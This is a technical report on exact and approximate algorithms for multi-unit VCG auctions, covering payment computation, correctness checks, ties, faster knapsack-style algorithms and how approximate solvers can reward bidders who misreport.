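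If that is too much, the auctioneer can repeatedly split the bidders in half. It merges the bidders in each half into one row, which is the starting point for computing every payment in the other half. It then does the same within each half, adding one quarter's bidders to the starting row before working on the other quarter. With 1,000 bidders, after about ten rounds each row covers everyone except a single bidder. Each round merges every bidder once, so the method takes about ten times as many steps as a single table, but it needs only about a dozen rows in memory at any time.

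Kothari and colleagues had already used forward and backward tables in 2004, for a buyer who pays suppliers. Their tables are indexed by cost, so they can't just try each division of the units. Instead, they walk through two rows in opposite directions, starting at the cheapest entry of one and the most expensive entry of the other. The same walk works with the lists of units and value described above. To find the welfare without B, it starts with A's smallest entry (no units) and C's largest (three units, worth 9).

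- Zero units for A and three for C fit, for a total of 9, so move up A's list.
- Two units for A and three for C fit, for a total of 16, so move up A's list again.
- Four units for A and three for C don't fit, so move down C's list.
- Four units for A and one for C fit, for a total of 15, and A's list ends.

The best total is 16, as before. As A takes more units, C's largest entry that still fits never gets larger, so the walk moves through each list in only one direction. Its length is therefore at most the combined length of the two lists.

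Similar savings exist in other auctions. *The Ad Types Problem* (2019), on assigning advertisements to slots, shows that computing all the VCG payments takes at most a constant factor longer than computing the allocation. Rerunning the allocation algorithm for each advertiser would instead multiply the time by the number of advertisers. The paper's method derives the payments from the lowest slot prices consistent with the allocation. The five-unit sale has no clearing price per unit, so its auctioneer needs the second set of tables.

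### Reading price lists from the tables

The same rows also give each bidder's private price list, on which the price of q units is the amount by which the other bidders' maximum total value falls when they have q fewer units to share. To compute one price, the auctioneer joins the rows on either side of the bidder, once for all m units and once for m − q units, and subtracts the second total from the first.

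The row for B and C shows the most they can get from five, four, three, two, one and zero units: 14, 14, 10, 4, 4 and 0. A's prices for one to five units are therefore 0, 4, 10, 10 and 14. A's profit would be 7 − 4 = 3 from two units and 11 − 10 = 1 from four, so A gets two units. For C, one unit costs 17 − 11 = 6 and three cost 17 − 7 = 10. C bid only 4 and 9 for these, so it prefers to win nothing. The auctioneer can therefore tell C after the sale that a bid for one unit needed to exceed 6 to win.

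Computing a price for every option in every bid takes about m·N additions, as many as filling one more table.

### Checks on a finished run

A mistake in the program can produce a plausible allocation with the wrong payments. Several relationships must hold in every correct run, and the auctioneer can test them at almost no cost. Write W for the welfare of the chosen allocation. For every bidder i,

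$$W - \hat v_i(x_i) \;\le\; W_{-i} \;\le\; W.$$

The left side is the others' value in the chosen allocation. The first inequality is why VCG payments are never negative, and the second is why honest bidders never lose money. Subtracting the others' value from all three terms gives

$$0 \;\le\; p_i \;\le\; \hat v_i(x_i).$$

A negative payment means that W_{−i} is too low or that the auctioneer used the wrong allocation. A payment above the winner's bid means that welfare would be higher without that winner, so the auctioneer missed a better allocation. Suppose a faulty solver for the five-unit sale gave four units to A and one to C, for a welfare of 15. The correct welfare without B is 16, so this allocation is not optimal. The correct welfare without C is 17, so C would pay 17 minus A's bid of 11, or 6, although C bid only 4 for its unit.

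Passing these tests doesn't prove that the allocation is optimal. In the four-unit sale at the start of this report, the best allocation gives units to all three bidders and has a welfare of 20. A faulty solver that gave two units each to A and B would reach 19. The correct welfare is 16 without A, 17 without B and 19 without C, none of which exceeds 19. A would pay 7 for units it values at 10, B would pay 7 for units it values at 9, and C would pay nothing. The faulty allocation passes every test, even though C should have won a unit. C's price list exposes the error because it shows a price of 4 for one unit, which C values at 5.

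A stronger test uses both sets of tables. Wherever the list of bidders is split in two, joining the row for the bidders before the split with the row for those after it must give W. In the five-unit sale, joining A's row with the row for B and C gives 7 + 10 = 17, and joining the row for A and B with C's row also gives 17. An error in one set of tables will often make these totals differ. The test won't catch a bid that the program misread, because both sets of tables contain the same mistake.

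The auctioneer can sometimes confirm the optimum without relying on any table. By the argument used for clearing prices, no allocation can have a welfare above p·m plus the sum of the bidders' highest profits at any price p per unit. In the five-unit sale, at a price of 3⅓, A's highest profit is ⅓, B's is 0 and C's is ⅔, so welfare is at most 16⅔ + 1 = 17⅔. Since all the bids are whole numbers, welfare can't be above 17. This test doesn't always confirm the optimum. In the earlier ten-unit sale, with one bid of 7 for six units and two bids of 5 for five, the lowest limit at any price is 11, but the best allocation reaches only 10.

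An auctioneer can test a program before a sale by running it on small auctions, where a second program can list every allocation. When all the bids have diminishing marginal values, the auctioneer can also compare the program's result with that of a simpler method. Funaro and colleagues checked their program this way for a single resource, using an algorithm by Maillé and Tuffin that works only for concave bids.

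Tests on examples can still miss errors. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (Caminati, Kerber and colleagues, 2013) instead applies the proof checker Isabelle to VCG auctions of different items. It proves that every valid set of bids leads to exactly one outcome, that no item goes to two bidders and that no payment is negative. It also gives an algorithm for choosing the winners, proves that the algorithm matches the textbook definition, and uses Isabelle to turn it into a running program. The program is correct as long as the definitions and Isabelle are. Writing such proofs takes a lot of work and skill, as the paper acknowledges.

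Computers usually add decimal amounts with small rounding errors that depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right typically gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. The two sets of tables add the bids in different orders, so a payment that should be zero may come out slightly negative and trigger a false alarm. Storing all amounts as whole cents avoids this.

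### Ties

Sometimes several allocations have the same highest welfare. Suppose A had bid 13 for four units instead of 11. Giving A two units and B three would then yield a welfare of 17, as would giving A four and C one. The payments depend on which allocation the auctioneer picks.

| | Two units to A, three to B | Four units to A, one to C |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 4 | 10 |
| B pays | 10 | 0 |
| C pays | 0 | 4 |
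| A's profit | 3 | 3 |
| B's profit | 0 | 0 |
| C's profit | 0 | 0 |
| Seller's revenue | 14 | 14 |

The profits are the same in both cases. As *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming* points out, an honest bidder's profit is W − W_{−i}, and neither term depends on which of the best allocations the auctioneer picks. Revenue is also the same, because it equals the welfare minus the bidders' profits. A bidder who wins in one of the best allocations but not in another has a profit of zero in both. Honest bidding therefore remains best under any rule for breaking ties.

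The auctioneer must compute the payments from the allocation it actually carries out. If it gave A two units but charged A the payment from the other allocation, A would pay 10 for units it values at 7. This can happen when the program that computes the payments breaks ties differently from the one that finds the winners.

A fixed tie-breaking rule also ensures that two runs on the same bids produce the same winners. Caminati and colleagues describe a typical rule that draws a random number for each pairing of a bidder with a set of items it might receive, then chooses the tied allocation whose numbers have the largest sum. Without such a rule, the winner depends on the order in which the program compares the options, and a bidder listed first may win every tie.

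## Faster exact algorithms and their limits

The textbook table has a column for every unit for sale, even when each bidder can win only a tiny part of the supply. Suppose 10,000 bidders compete for 500,000 units, and each lists 100 options, one for each quantity from 1 to 100. The bids contain a million options, so filling the table takes m·N = 5 × 10¹¹ steps, or more than eight minutes at a billion steps per second.

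Pawlewicz replaces this with an algorithm whose running time grows as N + w⁴, where w is the largest quantity any one bidder can win. In the example, the w⁴ term is 10⁸ steps, ignoring constants, and the number of units for sale no longer affects the running time. The algorithm finds an allocation that is optimal for slightly fewer than m units, then corrects it. The correction needs only a small table because some optimal allocation is always close to the starting one.

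### The starting allocation

One bidder's options, including winning nothing, can be drawn as points on a graph with quantity on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis. A string pulled tight over the top of these points touches some of them and passes above the rest. The string's two ends and the points where it bends are the corners of the bid's upper hull. The string gets flatter from left to right, so it describes an imaginary bidder with diminishing marginal values. This bidder values every quantity at least as highly as the real bidder does.

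Each straight piece of the string represents an upgrade from one corner to the next. In the five-unit sale, A bids 7 for two units or 11 for four, B bids 10 for three, and C bids 4 for one or 9 for three. All of these options are corners, so there are five upgrades.

| Upgrade | Extra units | Extra value | Value per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 4 | 4.00 |
| A, from 0 to 2 | 2 | 7 | 3.50 |
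| B, from 0 to 3 | 3 | 10 | 3.33 |
| C, from 1 to 3 | 2 | 5 | 2.50 |
| A, from 2 to 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |

The auctioneer accepts upgrades from the top of the list until one doesn't fit. C gets one unit and A gets two. B's upgrade needs three units and only two remain, so the auctioneer stops, with three units sold for a total value of 11. (If several upgrades tie with the one that failed, the auctioneer may still accept those that fit.)

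At a price of 3.40 per unit, A's most profitable quantity is two, C's is one and B's is zero, so the price clears a sale of three units. By the earlier argument about clearing prices, no other allocation of three units is worth more than this one. In general, the slope at which the auctioneer stops serves as the clearing price.

C's second upgrade would have fit into the two remaining units, for a total of 16. The auctioneer leaves it out because the rest of the method needs a starting allocation that is optimal for the number of units it uses, and another allocation of five units reaches 17.

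Fewer than w units remain unsold, because the upgrade that didn't fit needs at most w. A selection method like the one for finding a median can find the stopping point without sorting all the upgrades. Its running time is proportional to the number of upgrades, so this stage takes on the order of N steps if each bid already lists its options by quantity.

### Why some optimum is close by

The best allocation of five units gives B three more units and C one fewer than the starting allocation does. Pawlewicz proves that there is always an optimal allocation that differs from the starting one in the quantities of at most 2w − 1 bidders, regardless of how many bidders take part.

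To see why, take an optimal allocation that changes as few bidders as possible from the starting allocation, and suppose that some of its gains and losses cancel exactly, such as one bidder gaining three units and another losing three. Making only these changes to the starting allocation would keep the number of units the same, so it could not raise the total value. Reversing them in the optimal allocation therefore loses no value and gives another optimal allocation that changes fewer bidders, which contradicts the choice of allocation. So no group of its changes can cancel.

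A list of changes with no cancelling group has at most 2w − 1 entries. Vaughn (2026) proves this in *Simpler Algorithms for Knapsack, Subset Sum, and Min-Plus Convolution* by adding the changes one at a time, choosing a gain whenever the running total is below w and a loss otherwise. When one kind runs out, the rest can be added in any order. The running total stays between 0 and 2w − 1. It never repeats a value, because the changes in between would then cancel. The range contains 2w integers and the total starts at one of them, so there can be at most 2w − 1 changes.

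Suppose w is 4, three bidders gain 4 units each and three lose 3 each. The running total goes 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, with no repeats. If four bidders gain 4 and five lose 3, it goes 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4. Between the two visits to 4 there are three gains and four losses, each totaling 12 units. Undoing these seven changes leaves one gain and one loss, with the same net change of one unit.

Pawlewicz's version of the argument also shows that the bidders who gain receive at most w(w − 1) extra units in total, and that the others give up fewer than that. These limits determine the size of the final table.

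### The candidates and the final table

Every option outside the starting allocation is a candidate change that alters the quantity by between −w and w and also alters the value. The auctioneer groups the candidates by change in quantity and keeps the 2w most valuable in each group. There are at most 2w groups, so at most 4w² candidates remain. With w = 100, that is at most 40,000 of about a million candidates.

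Discarding the rest does not reduce the optimal value. Suppose an optimal allocation uses a discarded candidate that gives some bidder five extra units. The allocation changes the quantities of at most 2w − 1 bidders, and no bidder has two candidates in the same group. At least one of the 2w kept candidates for five extra units therefore belongs to a bidder whose quantity the allocation does not change. Switching to that candidate uses the same number of units and is worth at least as much.

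The last stage uses a standard table for the surviving candidates, with one column for each total change in quantity from −w(w − 1) to w(w − 1). For the five-unit sale, the candidates are as follows.

| Change | Units | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A, from 2 to 0 | −2 | −7 |
| A, from 2 to 4 | +2 | +4 |
| B, from 0 to 3 | +3 | +10 |
| C, from 1 to 0 | −1 | −4 |
| C, from 1 to 3 | +2 | +5 |

Two units are left over, so the total change in units allocated can be at most +2. The best choice is to give B three units and take away C's one unit, which adds 10 − 4 = 6 and brings the welfare to 17. The same table also gives the best welfare for supplies of three to seven units, which is 11, 14, 17, 21 and 21 respectively. In general, one run covers w + 1 consecutive supplies.

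The candidates include options below the hull, such as D's bid for one unit in the earlier sale to D and E. The starting allocation in that sale gives E two of the three units, and D's bid becomes a candidate again for the last unit.

With w = 100, the final table has 19,801 columns and up to 40,000 candidates, so it takes about 8 × 10⁸ steps, or less than a second. The advantage shrinks quickly as w grows. If the same million options ranged up to 500 units, the final table would take as many steps as the textbook one. For the five-unit sale, the final table is worse than the textbook one, with 25 columns instead of 6.

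The method can handle one large bidder. The auctioneer can try each of that bidder's options in turn and solve the rest of the auction with the remaining units, which multiplies the running time by the number of options in that bid. Pawlewicz also describes a version for small whole-number values and large quantities. Its running time grows as N plus the fourth power of the largest value in any bid.

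### Payments without starting again

If 500,000 units are for sale and each bidder can win at most 100, selling them all takes at least 5,000 winners. With 5,000 winners, rerunning the algorithm without each one in turn, at 10⁸ steps per run, would take 5 × 10¹¹ steps. Filling the textbook table takes the same number of steps, and using it to compute every payment takes about twice as many.

The auctioneer can avoid rerunning the algorithm for each winner by keeping the same starting allocation. If it removes one winner, the other bidders still have their most profitable quantities at the old price, so their allocation is still optimal for the units it uses. Fewer than 2w units are now left over, instead of fewer than w. The argument about cancelling changes still holds with 2w in place of w, so a somewhat wider table and longer candidate lists are enough for every winner. Merging these candidates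 forwards and backwards, as in the textbook method for payments, then gives the welfare without each winner. The total time still grows as N + w⁴, with a larger constant.

In the five-unit sale, removing A leaves C with one unit, worth 4, and four units unallocated. Giving B three of those adds 10, for a total of 14, which matches the welfare without A found earlier.

### A randomised improvement

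Vaughn reduces the time to about N + w²·min(n, w), ignoring logarithmic factors, or N + w³ with many bidders. The algorithm keeps Pawlewicz's starting allocation and method of choosing candidates. Pawlewicz posted his paper online in November 2026, two months after Vaughn's, but Vaughn cites the version in the proceedings of that year's European Symposium on Algorithms. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro developed the new algorithm and its proof under Vaughn's direction.

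The improvement is in the final table. Pawlewicz's table has to be so wide because an auctioneer who goes through the bidders one by one may reach all the gains before any of the losses. Vaughn instead assigns the bidders at random to the leaves of a binary tree and merges their tables in pairs up to the root. Gains and losses then tend to cancel within each branch, so the tables can be narrower.

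This helps only when w is large. For w = 100 and a failure probability of one in a million, the constants in Vaughn's proof require even the smallest tables to extend about 25,000 units on either side of zero, compared with 9,900 in Pawlewicz's.

The algorithm always returns an allocation that fits, but because it makes random choices, there is a probability of at most δ that the allocation isn't the best one. Honest bidding is then only nearly optimal under VCG, as a bidder can't expect to gain more than δ times the highest possible welfare by lying. If δ is one in a million and the highest possible welfare is $3 billion, the expected gain is at most $3,000.

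The problem is easier when bidders are single-minded, because it becomes an ordinary knapsack problem. In 2024, Bringmann and Jin independently found knapsack algorithms that take about N + w² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nobody has matched this speed for bids with several options.

### Adding a bidder is a convolution

These methods lose their advantage when many bidders can win a large share of the supply. The auctioneer then has to fill the textbook table, and can save time only by adding each bidder faster. The textbook algorithm adds a bidder by taking the (max,+)-convolution of the bidder's table of values with the previous row. For each quantity, this finds the best total value over all ways of splitting the units between the new bidder and the earlier ones. In the five-unit sale, the row for A and B is the convolution of A's table with B's. Most of the literature studies (min,+)-convolution,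 which is equivalent after negating all the values.

The direct method takes on the order of m² steps. Ordinary convolution, which multiplies and adds instead of adding and taking the maximum, takes only about m·log m steps with the fast Fourier transform. That transform needs subtraction to reverse addition, but no operation reverses a maximum in the same way, as Cygan, Mucha and colleagues (2017) point out for the minimum in *On problems equivalent to (min,+)-convolution*.

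If the new bidder has diminishing marginal values, the SMAWK algorithm, which Vaughn also uses, takes on the order of m steps to merge the bidder's table with any row. The search doesn't have to start afresh for each quantity, because the earlier bidders' share in the best split never falls as the number of units rises. Suppose that only one of 1,000 bidders has an arbitrary valuation, as in the Fallback auction, and that a million units are for sale. The auctioneer can start with that bidder's table and add the others in about 10⁹ steps instead of 10¹⁵.

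Small whole-number values also allow faster merges, because bid tables never decrease. *Barely Monotone (min, +)-Convolution in Truly Subquadratic Time* (Hajiaghayi, Mittal and Seddighin, 2026) reviews algorithms for such tables that take about m·√P steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where P is the largest value in either table. If 100 bidders each bid up to $10,000 in whole dollars for a million units, P is at most a million and each merge takes about 10⁹ steps. The textbook method needs up to 10¹⁰ steps, since each bid can rise at most 10,000 times.

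### The hypothesis that quadratic time was necessary

For arbitrary tables, researchers had found only slight improvements on m² steps. In 2017 Cygan and colleagues hypothesized that no algorithm takes m^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0, even if it may also spend time polynomial in the number of digits of the values.

They also proved that convolution can merge two tables in m^(2−ε) steps for some ε > 0 if and only if the ordinary knapsack problem can be solved in (n + m)^(2−ε) steps for some ε > 0. The proof is a cycle of reductions from convolution through two simpler checking problems to a knapsack with unlimited copies of each item, then to the ordinary knapsack and back to convolution, so a fast algorithm for any of these problems gives fast algorithms for all of them. For an auction with about as many single-minded bidders as units, the hypothesis therefore meant that no algorithm could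 be faster than the textbook table by more than a small factor.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted it by giving faster algorithms for two older problems. 3SUM, which asks whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, can be solved in n^1.9992 steps instead of about n². All-pairs shortest paths, which asks for the distance between every two points of a network, can be solved in n^2.9995 steps instead of about n³. Anthropic's Claude discovered the central algorithm and checked the main results with the proof assistant Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended the algorithm.

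Convolution reduces to either problem. The route through shortest paths uses the (max,+)-product of two matrices, which replaces multiplying and adding in the ordinary matrix product with adding and taking the maximum. Cut one table into √m blocks of √m entries, and make each block a row of a matrix. To find the best total for k units, the auctioneer has to match each block against a stretch of the other table with the same length, read backwards. There are about m such stretches, and as columns they fill about √m square matrices. One merge therefore takes about √m products of √m × √m matrices. With the new algorithm, this takes

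$$\sqrt{m}\cdot(\sqrt{m})^{2.9995} = m^{1.99975}$$

steps. The route through 3SUM is slightly faster, at m^1.9996 according to Zhou (2026), in *Bounded Knapsack in Truly Subquadratic Time*.

### What the faster merge is worth

An auction with n full bid tables takes n − 1 merges, so the time falls from about n·m² steps to about n·m^1.9996. The algorithm assumes that all values are whole numbers no larger than some fixed power of m. With a million units, values of up to $10 billion in whole cents are at most m² and easily meet this assumption, but 40-digit values in a sale of 100 units would not. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also give a randomised version for arbitrary real numbers, which leads to merges in about m^1.999 steps on an idealised machine that adds and compares such numbers in one step.

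For a million units, m^0.0004 is about 1.006, so the number of steps falls by only about half of one per cent. Halving it would require an m with more than 750 digits. This calculation also ignores the constants, which the authors call "enormous". They describe the algorithms as potentially impractical in their current form.

Others improved the exponents within weeks. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (2026) presents a 3SUM algorithm that takes n^1.965 steps and avoids fast matrix multiplication. *Simple, Faster (min, +) Matrix Multiplication and APSP* (2026) presents a simpler, faster algorithm for the (min, +) matrix product. Starting from a still faster 3SUM algorithm, Zhou obtains merges in about m^1.9601 steps. For a million units, m^2 steps would be about 1.7 times as many, ignoring constant factors.

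Even this exponent helps only for bids with very many options. The textbook method adds a step bid with t options in m·t operations. For a million units, that is fewer than m^1.9601 unless t is above roughly 576,000, so the textbook table is the better choice for ordinary step bids.

Faster merging doesn't automatically improve the algorithms for small w either. Zhou explains that in the ordinary knapsack problem, the corrections to a greedy start can range over about w² units, so a table that covers them all has about w² entries. Zhou avoids this limit with a more elaborate method that takes about N + w^1.961 steps. The method handles single-minded bidders, but not bidders who choose among several options.

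### Time that grows with the quantities

The refuted hypothesis concerned problems that already had polynomial-time algorithms. The auction with short written bids is still NP-hard, because the running times of the new methods depend on the values of m or w, not on the number of digits in them. A merge takes at least m steps, since it has to write down the new row. Even at that minimum, adding n bidders would take n·m steps, which is still only pseudo-polynomial.

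Pawlewicz's algorithm is also limited by its dependence on w. In a hard auction built from a Partition problem with 40-digit numbers, w⁴ has about 160 digits. Even for one bidder who wants 500 million bonds, w⁴ is about 6 × 10³⁴.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams note a similar limit on their own results. Their method gives no faster algorithm for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. That problem is NP-hard, and the best known algorithms for its general form still take about 2ⁿ steps for n variables.

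## How an approximate solver makes lying pay

When many bidders state large quantities and precise values, the auctioneer may not have time to find the best allocation. A nearly best allocation is much easier to find, but the VCG formula then rarely makes honest bidding the best strategy. Some bidders can gain by lying, and honest winners can pay more than their units are worth to them.

### Rounding the values

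The table indexed by value is short when all the bids are small whole numbers. The standard approximation scheme makes them small by rounding. In the version that Nisan gives for identical units, ε is the fraction of welfare that the auctioneer is willing to lose, and v_max is the highest value any one bidder places on the whole supply. The auctioneer rounds every value down to a multiple of

$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon\, v_{\max}}{n}$$

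and then uses the table to find the allocation x with the highest total rounded value.

To see how much welfare this can lose, write r_i(k) for the rounded value of k units to bidder i, and x* for the truly best allocation. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_i v_i(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i r_i(x_i) &\ge \sum_i r_i(x^*_i)\\
&\ge \sum_i v_i(x^*_i) - n\delta\\
&\ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_i v_i(x^*_i).
\end{aligned}
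$$

The first line holds because rounding only lowers values and x is the best allocation for the rounded values. The second holds because each bidder's value falls by less than δ. The last step holds because nδ equals ε·v_max and the best welfare is at least v_max, since the auctioneer could give everything to one bidder.

Each rounded value is at most n/ε multiples of δ, so each total is at most n²/ε multiples. With step bids, the table therefore takes about N·n²/ε steps. In the earlier example, ten bidders each list ten options of up to $3 million in whole cents, and the exact table can take 3 × 10¹¹ steps. With ε at 1 per cent, δ is $3,000, totals are at most 10,000 multiples, and the table takes a million steps. The auctioneer loses less than $30,000 of welfare.

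If the valuations are black boxes, the auctioneer can use binary search to find the smallest quantity whose value reaches each multiple of δ, so the running time grows only logarithmically with m. Such a method is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS), because its running time is polynomial in both the length of the input and 1/ε.

Researchers have spent decades speeding up these schemes for the ordinary knapsack problem, which covers single-minded bidders. The 1975 scheme by Ibarra and Kim took about n + (1/ε)⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. By 2025 the best schemes took n + (1/ε)², and no scheme could be substantially faster if the convolution hypothesis held. After that hypothesis was disproved in October 2026, *A Note on Truly Subquadratic Time FPTAS for Knapsack* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave a randomised algorithm that takes about n + (1/ε)^1.981. For an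 error of 1 per cent, (1/ε)^1.981 is only 8 per cent smaller than (1/ε)², ignoring constants.

That result doesn't cover bidders who choose among several options. For bids with a fixed number of price ranges, Kothari and colleagues' scheme takes on the order of n³/ε steps. Computing every VCG payment multiplies this by only a logarithmic factor, as long as no single bidder is too important to the total.

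### A lie that rounding rewards

Nisan gives an example in which the auctioneer uses a rounding solver in the VCG formula. Two units are for sale, and two bidders each value one unit at 1.9 and two units at 3.1. The best allocation gives each bidder one unit, for a welfare of 3.8, and each would pay 3.1 − 1.9 = 1.2.

Now suppose the auctioneer rounds all values down to whole numbers, so one unit counts as 1 and two units as 3. Splitting the units gives a rounded total of 2, and giving both to one bidder gives 3, so one bidder gets both. That bidder pays 3.1, the other bidder's loss, and makes no profit. The other bidder gets nothing and pays nothing.

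Either bidder can do better by claiming that one unit is already worth 3 to it. Splitting the units then has a rounded total of 3 + 1 = 4, so each bidder gets one. The bidder who lied pays 1.2 for a unit worth 1.9 to it, a profit of 0.7.

Nisan notes that also computing the payments from the rounded values doesn't solve the problem. The bidder who got nothing could then claim that two units are worth 4 to it. It would win both, pay 3 and gain 0.1.

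Rounding to whole numbers is crude here, since it corresponds to an ε of about 0.65. Finer rounding reduces the gain from lying but doesn't remove it. If the auctioneer rounds down to the nearest 0.01 and each bidder values one unit at 1.909 and two at 3.811, the rounded values are 1.90 and 3.81. One bidder again gets both units, although splitting them is worth slightly more, and a bidder can gain 0.007 from the same kind of lie.

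### A lie that a greedy solver rewards

The five-unit sale shows a worse failure, in which an honest winner loses money. A bids 7 for two units or 11 for four, B bids 10 for three, and C bids 4 for one or 9 for three. Suppose the auctioneer goes through the upgrades in order of value per extra unit, accepting each one that fits and skipping the rest. Aggarwal and colleagues describe this order as a standard way to get good approximations to knapsack-like problems.

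As before, B's upgrade doesn't fit, so this solver moves on to C's second upgrade. It gives A two units and C three, for a welfare of 16, although 17 is possible.

To compute C's payment, the auctioneer runs the same solver without C. This time A's two units and B's three both fit, for a total of 17. With C present, the others get only 7, so C pays 17 − 7 = 10 for units it values at 9.

C can avoid the loss by hiding its one-unit option and bidding only 9 for three units. That is 3 per unit, less than A's 3.50 or B's 3.33, so the solver serves A and B first and finds the best allocation.

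| | All bids honest | C hides its one-unit option |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | 2 units to A, 3 to C | 2 units to A, 3 to B |
| Welfare | 16 | 17 |
| A pays | 5 | 0 |
| B pays | 0 | 9 |
| C pays | 10 | 0 |
| C's profit | −1 | 0 |
| Seller's revenue | 15 | 9 |

C's lie corrects the allocation, but the seller receives 4 less than the 13 it would receive with an exact solver and honest bids.

Capping each payment at the winner's bid would protect C from the loss but give it a different reason to lie. If C lowered its bid for three units from 9 to 8.5, the solver would make the same choices, so C would pay 8.5 and make a profit of 0.5.

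### Why the lies work

Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, explain both failures with one formula. Let x be the allocation that the solver finds, and let W̃_{−i} be the total it finds without bidder i. The first line of the earlier proof that honest bidding is best then becomes

$$\text{profit of } i = \Big[v_i(x_i) + \sum_{j\ne i}\hat v_j(x_j)\Big] - \widetilde W_{-i}.$$

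The bracket is the welfare measured with i's true values and the other bidders' reports. Bidder i still cannot influence the last term, so it can gain from a lie only if the lie leads the solver to an allocation that raises the bracket. C's profit is 16 − 17 = −1 when it is honest and 17 − 17 = 0 when it hides an option. In the rounding example, the lie raises the bracket from 3.1 to 3.8.

Lies can do harm even when bidders tell them only to improve the allocation, because each bidder measures the improvement against the others' reports, which may also be false and which the bidder has to guess. Nisan and Ronen illustrate this with a deliberately bad solver that always gives a single item to the second-highest bidder and charges the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million.

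Alice would do better to bid $1.5 million, just below Bob. Bob would then want to bid below Alice, and so on. If Alice bids $1.5 million and Bob drops too far, to $0.9 million, Carol has the second-highest bid and wins the item, although she values it least. No bidder has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, so the outcome depends on what the bidders believe about one another and how much risk they accept.

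Real solvers make subtler mistakes than this one, but few of them keep the auction truthful. Nisan and Ronen prove that in auctions of different items, the VCG formula stays truthful only if the solver in effect optimises exactly over a restricted set of allocations.

### Small errors in totals, large errors in payments

A VCG payment is the difference between two totals that may each be hundreds of times larger than the payment. Suppose the best welfare is $1,000,000 and the best without a certain bidder is $995,000. The bidder values the units it wins at $8,000, so the others get $992,000 and the correct payment is $995,000 − $992,000 = $3,000. Now suppose every total the solver finds is within 1 per cent of the best.

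- If the solver is exactly right with the bidder present but finds only $985,050 without it, the payment is 985,050 − 992,000 = −$6,950. The auctioneer would have to pay the bidder to take the units.
- If the solver is exactly right without the bidder but finds only $990,000 with it, of which the others get $982,000, the payment is 995,000 − 982,000 = $13,000. The bidder loses $5,000.

Neither total is off by more than 1 per cent, but each error in the payment is more than three times the correct payment. In the five-unit sale, an example of the second case, C lost money because the solver's total with C was wrong, although its total without C was exactly right.

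Nisan reports such a case from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, which was planning to buy back broadcasting spectrum from television stations. Its optimisation programs provably reached 97 per cent efficiency, but putting their results into the VCG formula gave nonsensical payments, some of them negative. The regulator pays the stations in such a purchase, so a negative payment presumably means that a station would have paid to give up its frequencies. Nisan mentions the case only in a footnote and gives no amounts. He was writing in January 2014, two years before the auction opened, so these were trial calculations and no station was asked to pay.

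### Near-optimal schedules in electricity markets

Electricity markets provide the best-documented cases of nearly equal solutions leading to very different payments. In American wholesale markets, a system operator decides each day which power stations will run the next day. Start-up costs and minimum outputs make this a hard optimisation problem, known as unit commitment. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs explain in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets* that the operator's software stops once it has proved that its schedule is within a set tolerance of the best one, or when its time runs out.

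These markets don't use VCG payments. The operator sets a price per megawatt-hour (MWh), usually equal to the running cost of the station that would supply the next MWh, and adds side-payments for scheduled stations that would otherwise lose money. This can be unstable, as an invented example shows. A city needs 100 MWh. Station 1 can supply 80 MWh at $20 each. The other 20 can come from station 2, which supplies up to 40 MWh at $50 each, or from station 3, which supplies up to 30 MWh at $21 each but costs $600 to start.

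| | Stations 1 and 2 run | Stations 1 and 3 run |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $2,600 | $2,620 |
| Price per MWh | $50 | $21 |
| Station 1's profit | $2,400 | $80 |
| Consumers pay | $5,000 | $2,700 |

The $2,700 includes a $600 side-payment for station 3's start-up cost. The two schedules' costs differ by less than 1 per cent, so software with a 1 per cent tolerance could stop at either one, and station 1's profit would depend on which one it found.

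Johnson and colleagues first showed, using an older solution method called Lagrangian relaxation, that schedules of similar total cost can produce different surpluses. This raises problems of fairness, incentives and efficiency, according to Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*. Sioshansi and colleagues then found the same effect with mixed-integer programming, which operators now use. A tighter tolerance does not reliably remove the effect. *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2023) reports earlier findings that prices can behave erratically even as schedules approach the best one.

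In this case the instability comes from the pricing rule, because the price depends on which stations the schedule has switched on. Eldridge and colleagues compared four pricing rules on a set of test cases, four of them as large as real markets. Two of the rules depend on the chosen schedule, and both moved large amounts of money between participants when one near-optimal schedule replaced another. The other two calculate the price as if stations could be partly switched on, regardless of the chosen schedule. Eldridge and colleagues prove a limit on how much money these two rules can move.

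In the invented example, station 3 costs $600/30 + $21 = $41 per MWh at full output, so under either schedule the price would be $41 and station 1 would earn $1,680. Consumers would pay $4,280 or $4,300, depending on the schedule. This remedy doesn't work for VCG auctions, where each payment is a separate difference and there is no common price to stabilise.

### Limiting the gain from a lie

One way to defend approximate VCG is to accept that lying can pay and limit how much. Kothari and colleagues consider a solver whose total, multiplied by 1 + ε, is always at least the best possible total. Let W* be the highest welfare that any allocation can reach, measured with bidder i's true values and the other bidders' reports. An honest bidder i makes a profit of at least W*/(1 + ε) − W̃_{−i}. However it lies, its profit cannot be more than W* − W̃_{−i}. The gain from lying is therefore at most

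$$W^* - \frac{W^*}{1+\varepsilon} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,W^*.$$

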